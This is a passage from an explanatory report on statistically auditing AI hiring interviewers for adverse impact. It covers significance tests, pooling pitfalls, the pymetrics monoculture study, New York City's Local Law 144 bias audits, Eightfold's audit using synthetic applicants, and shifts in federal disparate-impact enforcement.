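The z-test relies on a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when only a handful of people advance. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead. It holds fixed the number of applicants from each group and the total number who advanced, then calculates how often a random draw would give a result at least as lopsided.

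In one of the EEOC's examples, 20 men and 10 women apply and the employer selects three men and one woman, giving an impact ratio of 0.67. Of the 27,405 ways to choose four people from 30, 4,845 include no women and 11,400 include exactly one, so a random draw would select one woman or none 59% of the time. It would select no women 18% of the time. Since that is the most extreme outcome possible against women, no result in a group this small could be statistically significant evidence against the employer. The agencies advise looking at a longer period.

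The two tests can give different answers in borderline cases. Suppose 2 of 12 women and 8 of 14 men advance for a shift lead job. The chance of such a large gap is about 3.4% by the z-test and 5.1% by Fisher's test, so only the z-test result is significant at the usual 5% level. Fisher's test is the better choice here, but it assumes that the number advancing was fixed beforehand, as when the employer takes the ten best applicants. If everyone above a pass mark advances, the number isn't fixed, and Fisher's test tends to be too cautious.

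The agencies also suggest checking whether one different hiring choice would reverse the gap, which needs no statistics. If 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants get jobs, the ratio is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate just under 19%. In such cases, the agencies consider it inappropriate to demand validity evidence, unless the pattern continues over time.

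### Testing many jobs at once

Testing many jobs for adverse impact makes a false alarm more likely, as making many comparisons in a paired test does. With 20 jobs and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy for false alarms from running many tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It makes false alarms rare but also misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor sorts the results from lowest to highest p-value and gives each its own threshold, which is 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. With ten tests, the thresholds rise from 0.5% to 5%. The auditor then finds the last result that meets its threshold and flags it and every result before it.

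| Rank | Probability of the gap by chance | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

The vendor would flag five jobs without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg, and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the share of flagged jobs that are false alarms, to 5% on average.

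A correction is useful to a vendor that wants to know how widespread a problem is. It is a weaker defense for the employer with the fourth job, because the evidence about that employer's own applicants is the same whether the vendor has one customer or ten.

### How pooling hides adverse impact

Vendors often have too few applicants for any one job and are tempted to combine the data from several jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs.

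| | Men advancing | Women advancing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift driver | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Order clerk | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs have severe adverse impact, in opposite directions, and the total shows none.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap that neither job has. Suppose the driver interview advances 80% of both men and women, and the clerk interview advances 40% of both. If 150 men and 50 women apply to be drivers, and 50 men and 150 women apply to be clerks, then 140 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women advance overall. The pooled ratio is 0.71, even though men and women advance at the same rate within each job.

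The EEOC allows an employer to pool results across jobs for a test that it gives and uses in the same way for each, but the employer must still check the overall selection process separately for each job. An AI interviewer might qualify for pooling if it asks every applicant the same questions and applies the same pass mark. It would not qualify if the questions, rating scales or scoring models differed by job, because it would then in effect be several different interviews.

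### Four million applications screened by one vendor

The largest study of this problem, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 4,197,168 applications screened by a company called pymetrics. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3,372,132 people submitted these applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, rather than being interviewed, to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database did. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted anyone above 0.5 as recommended.

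Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing by the white rate gives ratios of 0.97 for Hispanic, 0.91 for Asian and 0.90 for Black applicants. The researchers' own ratios, averaged across positions, are lower (0.92, 0.87 and 0.84) but still above 0.80. Earlier research by pymetrics staff also found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

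Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the pooled z-test was significant, and they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to the affected positions |
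|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% (82) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% (47) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% (6) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% (4) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions the researchers could test for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. The affected positions account for about a quarter of applications from Black applicants because they drew many applications. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study for general readers, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. The paper reports that 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one affected position.

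If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group in each affected position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Adverse impact was more common in some occupations than in others. After correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Combining positions by occupation hid adverse impact almost as much as combining all positions. Only architecture and engineering had overall ratios below 0.80, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures come from just 8 and 10 positions. Adverse impact by sex was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

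These results are strong evidence that a vendor's overall ratio can look acceptable while many of its clients have a problem. They also suggest that testing a model only before its release is not enough. The company tried to remove such gaps from every model it built, and a study it funded, conducted by outside researchers, found that the seven models they inspected had been constrained in this way. Later applicants evidently differed from the people the company had used to build and check its models.

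The researchers worked independently. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto publication. Their criterion is narrower than the Guidelines' in one respect, since it leaves out positions where the ratio was above 0.80 but the difference was statistically and practically significant.

The study can't show that the affected employers broke the law, because it had no measure of whether the games predicted job performance or whether a fairer alternative was available. It also had no data on whom the employers finally hired. Many applicants lived outside the United States (the most common city was London), where Title VII often does not apply. Games may also produce different gaps from interviews, so 10.6% isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for AI interviewers.

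### The same people rejected again and again

About 534,000 people in the data applied to more than one position. Among those who applied to four, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact baseline based on each position's own rejection rate. At every number of applications, more people were rejected by every position than this baseline predicted. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

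Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year. Also, 42 models served positions at more than one company, and someone who applies to two employers using the same model gets only one assessment.

The researchers compared this pattern with the experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies to test the effect of distinctively Black names. In that experiment, the share of applicants ignored by every employer was about what would be expected if employers decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess in their own data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

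But the comparison can't establish this. Kline's team designed its fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers deciding independently would all tend to reject the weakest applicants, and that alone would push the rate of complete rejection above the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that they have no measure of applicant quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection, though not the one on adverse impact.

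In an experiment that would be impossible with human recruiters, they also drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with every model it could still run, which gave results for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone was recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to models that had screened similar sets of applicants. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

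If an AI interviewing vendor lets employers share a recorded interview or a scoring model, the same people could keep failing across employers. Impact ratios would not reveal this, because they compare groups rather than track individuals. To detect it, the vendor would have to link each person's results across its clients.

### Which stage and which cut-off

Hiring usually has several stages, and the impact ratio depends on which one the employer measures. In the worked case, 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men passed the AI interview. If the employer then hires 24 of those women and 30 of those men, it has hired 12% of each group. The impact ratio is 1.0 for the whole hiring process but 0.75 for the interview.

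The agencies first look at the overall result of the selection process for each job, which they call the bottom line. If it shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine the separate stages. This policy guides their enforcement efforts and has never applied to complaints from individual applicants. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees seeking promotion to supervisor at a state agency had passed a written test at 68% of the white rate, but the state went on to promote a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the Black employees who failed the test could still sue. An employer that uses an AI interview to reject people should therefore test that stage separately for adverse impact.

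Small gaps also compound across stages. If women advance at 0.90 times the men's rate at each of three stages, the ratio at every stage is above the threshold, but the overall ratio is 0.90³, or 0.73, which is below it.

The cut-off matters just as much, because a small difference in average scores, such as the racial gaps in structured interviews, lowers the impact ratio more when fewer people advance. In the table, group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower, and both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

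| Group A advancing | Group B advancing | Impact ratio | B's rejection rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0.94 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.63 | 1.04 |

With a low pass mark, the impact ratio looks acceptable even though group B's members are 50% more likely to be rejected than group A's, as in the arrest-record example. An auditor who reports only the impact ratio will miss this difference.

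Under the Guidelines, employers should normally set a pass mark at the level of acceptable performance on the job. The employer should choose the mark before looking at the ratios, because an employer who tries ten marks can usually find one that makes the ratios look good.

The audit must also use the cut-off that recruiters apply. Some pymetrics clients divided applicants into three or five bands, so the impact at those employers may differ from what the researchers calculated with a single threshold of 0.5. If an AI interviewer produces scores but no decisions, the auditor can compare scoring rates instead, as New York City's bias audits do.

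### Applicants who drop out

Suppose an employer invites 400 women and 400 men to an AI interview. 240 women and 320 men finish it, and half of the finishers in each group advance. Among those who finished, the impact ratio is 1. Among those invited, 120 of 400 women (30%) and 160 of 400 men (40%) advance, so the ratio is 0.75. Such a gap in completion is plausible, since Avery and colleagues found that women were less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

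The EEOC's answer partly supports the first calculation, because a person who withdraws voluntarily no longer counts as an applicant for the impact ratio. But an employer may have to justify requirements that discourage one group more than others, and it should keep records on everyone who applied at any stage.

It can be hard to tell whether a candidate withdrew voluntarily. Someone who takes another job did. The employer should count a candidate as assessed and not advanced if the call failed, the speech recognizer kept mishearing them, or they asked for captions and never got an answer. Because the software may record all of these candidates as "incomplete", the employer needs to know the reason for each unfinished interview, or at least for a random sample of them.

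It is safest to report three ratios: for finishing the interview, for advancing among those who finished, and for advancing among everyone invited. The third is the product of the first two as long as the same group has the highest rate each time. In this example, the ratios are 0.75, 1.0 and 0.75, so the employer should fix the interview experience rather than the scoring.

### Overlapping groups

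Separate ratios for sex and race can hide a problem that affects only one combination of the two. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 60 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 42 Black women advance. Women advance at 51% and men at 60%, a ratio of 0.85, and the figures are the same for Black applicants compared with white applicants. But Black women advance at 42%, compared with 60% for each of the other groups, a ratio of 0.70 with a z of about 2.5.

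The EEOC does not require employers to make such comparisons, reasoning that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The example shows how such a procedure can still have an adverse impact on a subgroup. The agencies accept, however, that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may indicate discrimination.

In the pymetrics data, Black women faced adverse impact in 8.5% of the positions tested and Black men in 9.7%, close to the 10.6% for Black applicants as a whole. But those positions received 44% of the applications from Black women and 35% of those from Black men.

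Smaller groups also make chance a bigger problem. If everyone in eight groups of 50 has a 50% chance of advancing, the highest group rate will typically be about 60% and the lowest about 40%, a ratio of 0.67 with no real difference between the groups. An auditor who compares many small groups therefore needs the significance tests and corrections even more. The EEOC generally lets employers skip the calculation for a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of both the local labor force and the applicants, but they must still keep the records.

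### Missing demographic data

All of these calculations require the employer to know which group each person belongs to. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask, so the data were not missing only because applicants declined to answer.

Bommasani and colleagues restricted the analysis to positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, instead of guessing the missing values. They expect that this led them to undercount the positions with adverse impact. They are probably right about the count, because they couldn't flag a position they couldn't test. But the ratios could be too high or too low if people who report their race tend to score differently from those who don't.

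A smaller amount of missing data can still reverse a result. Adding 150 applicants who did not state their sex, 60 of whom advanced, to the worked case would mean that data was missing for a quarter of applicants. Suppose half of the 150 are women. If all 60 who advanced were men, the women's rate would be 22% and the men's 49%, for a ratio of 0.44. If all 60 were women, the women's rate would be 44% and the men's 31%, so men would be the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.71. Neither extreme is likely.

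The employer can at least check whether people who leave the question blank advance at an unusual rate, and whether blanks are concentrated in one job or one stage of the campaign. Here 40% of those who left it blank advanced, compared with 36% of the others, which is mildly reassuring.

Improving how demographic data is collected is more effective than repairing the data afterward. An employer can invite every applicant to fill in a short voluntary form before the interview, explain that it uses the answers only to check for discrimination, and store them where neither the recruiters nor the scoring model can see them. The AI interviewer should never ask for this information. If applicants receive the form only at the end, the data will exclude everyone who dropped out, and the employer won't be able to calculate the impact ratio for finishing the interview.

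## New York City's bias audits

Employers can usually keep a low impact ratio private until an agency or a court asks for it, but New York City requires some employers to publish theirs. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may not screen applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has calculated the tool's impact ratios by race and sex within the past year. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city began enforcing it that July.

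### Which AI interviewers the law covers

The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in screening applicants. Screening at any stage counts, so a tool that only decides who gets a second interview can be covered.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then narrowed it. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool substantially assists or replaces judgment only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, had objected in *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) that an earlier draft of this test was narrower than the statute. The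 adopted rule still lets an employer rely heavily on a score without an audit, as long as another criterion counts at least as much.

| What the AI interviewer produces and how the employer uses it | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| A recording and transcript, which a recruiter judges | No |
| A score that counts for half, with the résumé and a test at a quarter each | Yes |
| A score, a résumé rating and a test that count for a third each | No |
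| A score that blocks an applicant the recruiter wanted to advance | Yes |
| A written summary that calls the applicant a "strong fit" | Probably, if it outweighs everything else |

An AI interviewer that gives no score, ranking, label or recommendation therefore falls outside the law. The rule specifically excludes software that only transcribes or translates. The system in the Philippine experiment mostly fits this description because recruiters made the hiring decisions. But it ended about 7% of interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement. If an LLM makes that judgment and nobody reviews it, the system is arguably classifying applicants even though it never issues a score.

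According to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, remote jobs tied to one, and employment agencies in the city. It does not cover software that searches for people who haven't yet applied.

### Auditors, notices and fines

The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep an approved list. A vendor may hire the auditor for its own product, which gives the auditor a reason to please the vendor in order to be hired again the next year.

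The employer has to stop using the tool if the latest audit is more than a year old. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for making sure the audit took place. It must post the following on the employment section of its website, or link to it there:

- the date of the audit and the source of the data
- the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and their impact ratios
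- the number of people left out because their race or sex was unknown
- the date the employer began using the tool

This information must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to request an accommodation or another selection process. A general notice on the employer's website is enough, so an applicant who applies through a job board may never see it. The rule does not require employers to provide an alternative process, so *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, overstates what applicants get when it describes a right to "opt out". A disabled applicant may still be entitled to an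 accommodation under other laws.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and for each additional violation on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so 30 days of use could lead to fines of up to $44,000. Fines for failing to give notice can add up faster because each failure is a separate violation.

### Two ways to calculate the ratio

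If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, as under the four-fifths rule.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of all applicants. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

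The auditor makes these calculations for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two, which gives 23 ratios. The federal agencies don't require the combinations. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and rate.

The scoring rate lets an auditor test a tool without knowing how employers use its scores, but few employers advance exactly the top half. In the warehouse example, 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men advanced, a ratio of 0.75. If 90 of the women (45%) and 135 of the men (54%) scored above the median, the scoring-rate ratio would be 0.83. The employer could then publish a ratio above four-fifths even though the ratio at its actual cut-off was below four-fifths.

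### Whose interviews count

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning results from real applicants. The data can come from several employers, but an employer that already uses the tool may rely on such an audit only if it gave the auditor its own data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data.

Because the companies don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job, a pooled audit can hide adverse impact in individual jobs, as pooling did in the pymetrics data. An employer could meet the city's requirement with a vendor's pooled ratio of 0.95 and never learn that its own ratio was 0.60.

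When there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set any standards for test data. The published summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. The city does not allow auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, for example from their names. This avoids wrong guesses but makes test data more common, because many employers never collect that information.

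### No passing mark

Local Law 144 requires an audit but does not require employers to act on the results. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although the published figure could help an applicant who sues for discrimination under another law.

The city's rule shows how low the ratios in a valid audit can be. It includes a made-up audit of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.58 for white applicants, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The rule presents these figures as an example of how to report results, with no suggestion that the employer should stop using the tool. Some of the groups are tiny, such as the 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median.

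The law also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. An AI interviewer that cuts off applicants who stammer, or can't transcribe deaf applicants' speech, could still have excellent impact ratios for every group the audit must cover.

### One audit of an AI interviewer

Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, has published a full audit of its AI Interviewer. The auditing firm, BABL AI, describes the system in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), dated June 29. The system asks questions aloud, transcribes the answers and asks a follow-up when an LLM judges an answer incomplete. Another LLM then scores the transcript from 0 to 5 on each of several criteria. Hiring managers see only the average of these scores.

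Eightfold ran the tests itself in May 2026. BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees and watched some of the analysis. But in the city's worked examples, the company hands over its data and the auditor conducts the audit. Checking a client's calculations is normal in financial auditing, which BABL AI models its method on, though it gives the client more control over what gets tested.

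| Comparison | Data | People or simulated interviews | Scoring rates | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Real interviews from 2025 | 1,250 men, 395 women | 75.4% and 74.7% | 0.990 (women) |
| Race and ethnicity | Synthetic interviews | 238 in each of 7 groups | 65.1% to 67.6% | 0.963 (Native American or Alaska Native) |
| Race and sex combined | Synthetic interviews | 119 in each of 14 groups | 64.7% to 68.9% | 0.939 (two groups) |
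| Age, which the law does not require | Real interviews from 2025, ages inferred | 121 over 40, 2,759 under 40 | 80.2% and 72.3% | 0.902 (under 40) |

BABL AI passed the system with several qualifications. It emphasized that the data were synthetic and warned that results could differ with real applicants. It did not certify the system as free of bias or decide whether the law covers it. Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) repeats most of these limits and lists characteristics that nobody tested, including disability, religion and national origin.

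The tests also used Eightfold's most common job descriptions, with the questions and scoring criteria that its LLM generates by default. Customers can change all of these, so an employer that replaces the default criteria with its own is using a version of the interviewer that the audit did not test.

### Why three quarters of applicants reached the median

At most half of a group of applicants can score above the group's median. Exactly half do in the city's made-up "culture fit" audit, but about 75% of the men and women in Eightfold's audit count as successes.

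The likely explanation is that the city's rule counts only scores above the median, while Eightfold's calculation counts scores "at or above" it. BABL AI's glossary quotes the city's definition, but its description of the method uses Eightfold's. If this is right, many applicants must have had exactly the median score, because the two definitions otherwise give nearly the same result.

The age table includes all 2,880 real applicants, and about 73% of them scored at or above the median. No more than 50% can have scored above it, so at least 23% must have scored exactly the median, assuming it was calculated from the same applicants. The scoring method makes ties likely because an average of a few ratings from 0 to 5 can take only a limited number of values if the ratings are whole numbers, and LLMs often give most answers the same rating.

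Counting ties as successes tends to push impact ratios toward 1 because it works like a lower pass mark. If two groups' average scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the impact ratio is 0.80 when half of the higher-scoring group passes and 0.89 when three quarters of it passes.

No one can recalculate the ratio for women from the published figures. If 25% of each sex tied on the median, about 50% of both would have scored above it, and the ratio would still be 0.99. But if 24% of men and 36% of women tied, then 51% of men and 39% of women would have scored above it, and the ratio would be 0.75. Such an uneven split is unlikely but consistent with the report. Eightfold could resolve this by publishing the number in each group who scored above, at and below the median.

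At least under Eightfold's definition, the result for women is fairly precise, with a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.93 to 1.06, well above four-fifths. A bigger weakness is that 1,235 of the 2,880 applicants (43%) had no recorded sex. If both tables used the same median, about 69% of those applicants scored at or above it, compared with 75% of those whose sex was recorded. A gap that size would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples, so the applicants missing from the comparison probably differ from those in it.

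### Synthetic applicants

Eightfold had too little data on race from real applicants, so it used an LLM to simulate candidates for its most common roles. The LLM used 12 personas, such as "competent", "anxious" and "evasive". Only the candidates' names, which an LLM also made up, indicated their race and sex.

The groups' results are more alike than results from separate candidates should be. I calculate from the published rates that between 77 and 82 of the 119 simulated candidates in each of the 14 combined groups reached the median. The highest and lowest groups were therefore five candidates apart, but if the interviews were independent, chance alone would usually put them about 18 apart. Eightfold most likely repeated much the same interviews with different names.

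That would be a sensible way to test whether names affect scores, and the audit is reasonable evidence that they have little effect on this system. But such a test is closer to a paired test for disparate treatment than to a measurement of adverse impact. Comparing simulated candidates who differ only in name can't detect bias against a way of speaking or unequal speech recognition errors. When Eightfold's researchers tested other companies' LLMs on real applications with the names removed, they found racial impact ratios as low as 0.64.

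An employer should therefore treat the 0.963 for race as the result of a name test, even though it appears in the same format as ratios from real applicants. The city's rules allow this substitution, and BABL AI disclosed it clearly.

### How many employers publish audits

Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers soon after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 of them, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.80.

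These figures are out of date, and they didn't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer that posts nothing may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" a decision, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see how much weight the employer gives a score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers with poor ratios also have more reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them, so the published audits may show better ratios than is typical.

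The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these instances involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

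The 17 are possible violations, not a count of companies found guilty. The city took the 32 employers from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU, of employers that had already published audits, so they were not a random sample. The review therefore suggests that even employers that try to comply often make mistakes, but it can't show how many others published nothing.

Complaints were unlikely to fill that gap. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Operators told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants also have to know that a tool scored their interview before they can complain about it, and employers that skip the audit may not notify applicants either.

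### The city's reply and enforcement since

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, track whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

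The department has had a new commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), November client advice from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. It advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. According to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October article in the New York labor newspaper The Chief, Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

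Employers therefore have more reason to expect an investigation than they did in 2025. But no new penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026, so tougher enforcement of this law is still a prediction. *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### Why a random scorer would do well

An AI interviewer that scored applicants at random would show little disparity between groups in a large audit, because about half of every group would score above the median. Local Law 144 does not require evidence that scores predict job performance, so an employer needs a separate validation study to test whether they do.

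The required calculations use only scores or decisions, so they don't test whether the interviewer followed its protocol. This matters for Eightfold's product because BABL AI reports that the product's LLM writes the questions from the job description, a feedback form and the candidate's résumé. If the résumé affects the questions, two applicants for the same job may get different interviews. Eightfold says the questions are based on the job description and that customers can review them, so an employer should ask whether every applicant gets the same approved list.

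An audit based on real applicants can also miss disparate treatment. An interviewer might give men more hints and women more probes, and the effects on their scores might cancel out. A low impact ratio doesn't prove disparate treatment either.

The city's requirements are a minimum, and an auditor may add other calculations. The most useful addition would be impact ratios for each job at the employer's actual cut-off, including applicants who started the interview but didn't finish. An employer that already has enough interviews for a meaningful audit could calculate these ratios from the same records, provided it also recorded why interviews ended early.

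## EEOC guidance, state laws and lawsuits

New York City makes some employers publish their impact ratios but doesn't penalize them for low ones. Discrimination law determines whether a low ratio has legal consequences. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing that law against unintentional discrimination, but applicants can still sue, and several states have added their own rules.

### What the EEOC advised in 2022 and 2023

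The EEOC published two documents on AI hiring tools. The first, from May 2022, explained how the ADA applies to them. An employer could violate the ADA by refusing an accommodation that an applicant needed to be rated fairly. It could also violate the ADA by using a tool that asked about disabilities before a job offer, or that screened out a disabled person who could do the job with an accommodation.

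Two of the EEOC's examples resemble AI interviewing. Video software that judges problem-solving ability from speech patterns is unlikely to score an applicant with a speech impediment fairly. A chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment may screen out someone who stopped working for medical treatment. The agency also warned that a vendor's tests for race or sex bias don't cover disability.

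In the second document, from May 2023, the EEOC applied the Uniform Guidelines to software that makes or informs hiring decisions. It called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb and warned that a ratio above 0.80 doesn't guarantee that a tool is lawful. An employer could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had wrongly assured the employer that the tool had no adverse impact. The EEOC therefore encouraged employers to ask vendors how they had tested their products and to keep checking their own results.

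Neither document was binding. Both explained employers' statutory duties, which remained in force after the EEOC took the documents off its website in January 2025.

### How federal enforcement changed

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules (Executive Order 14281). In a June 2026 press release, the Justice Department quoted the order's claim that disparate impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

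In September 2025, reports emerged that the EEOC would end investigations of charges alleging only disparate impact, according to the office of Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House workforce committee. Under that policy, the EEOC can still consider a charge from an applicant whom an AI interviewer asked about childcare because she is a woman, but not one from Black applicants whose scores fell because of transcription errors, unless they also have evidence of intentional discrimination.

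On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), singles out the Uniform Guidelines, partly because in its view they require too much of employers trying to prove a test is valid. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation in the Guidelines for criterion-related validity alone.

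The Guidelines were still in effect on the day of the opinion. In July, the EEOC listed their rescission among its plans. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes this as a statement of intent. Law360 has since reported that the agency sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. A proposal normally has to go through public comment and become a final rule before it takes effect.

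The Office of Personnel Management, another of the sponsoring agencies, sets rules for federal hiring. It removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations on July 31. The law firm NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers.

If the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, the four-fifths rule will lose its main official source, but Title VII has never included an 80% threshold. Courts could still look at impact ratios and significance tests.

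### What applicants can still claim

The Office of Legal Counsel can't amend a statute or overrule a court. Its opinion is neither a judicial finding nor a legislative change, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes. The opinion also leaves private and state-law claims in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

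| What happened | Will the EEOC investigate? | Can the applicant sue? |
|---|---|---|
| The interviewer asked only women about childcare | It can | Yes, under Title VII |
| Black applicants advanced at a much lower rate, with no evidence of intent | Not on that basis alone | Yes, under Title VII |
| Applicants over 40 advanced at a much lower rate, with no evidence of intent | Not on that basis alone | In some courts |
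| A deaf applicant asked for captions and got none | It can | Yes, under the ADA |

The third row depends on location. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. A California federal court has held that applicants can sue too.

An applicant normally has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under any of these statutes, even if the agency won't investigate it. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, filed his charge in June 2021. The EEOC dismissed it in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), and Mobley sued three months later.

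Without the EEOC, though, these claims are harder to bring, because the agency can demand an employer's records during an investigation. A rejected applicant knows only their own result and may not know that software produced it. Employers therefore face a lower risk of a claim than before 2025, but their duties under Title VII have not changed.

### Does disparate impact law push employers to balance by race?

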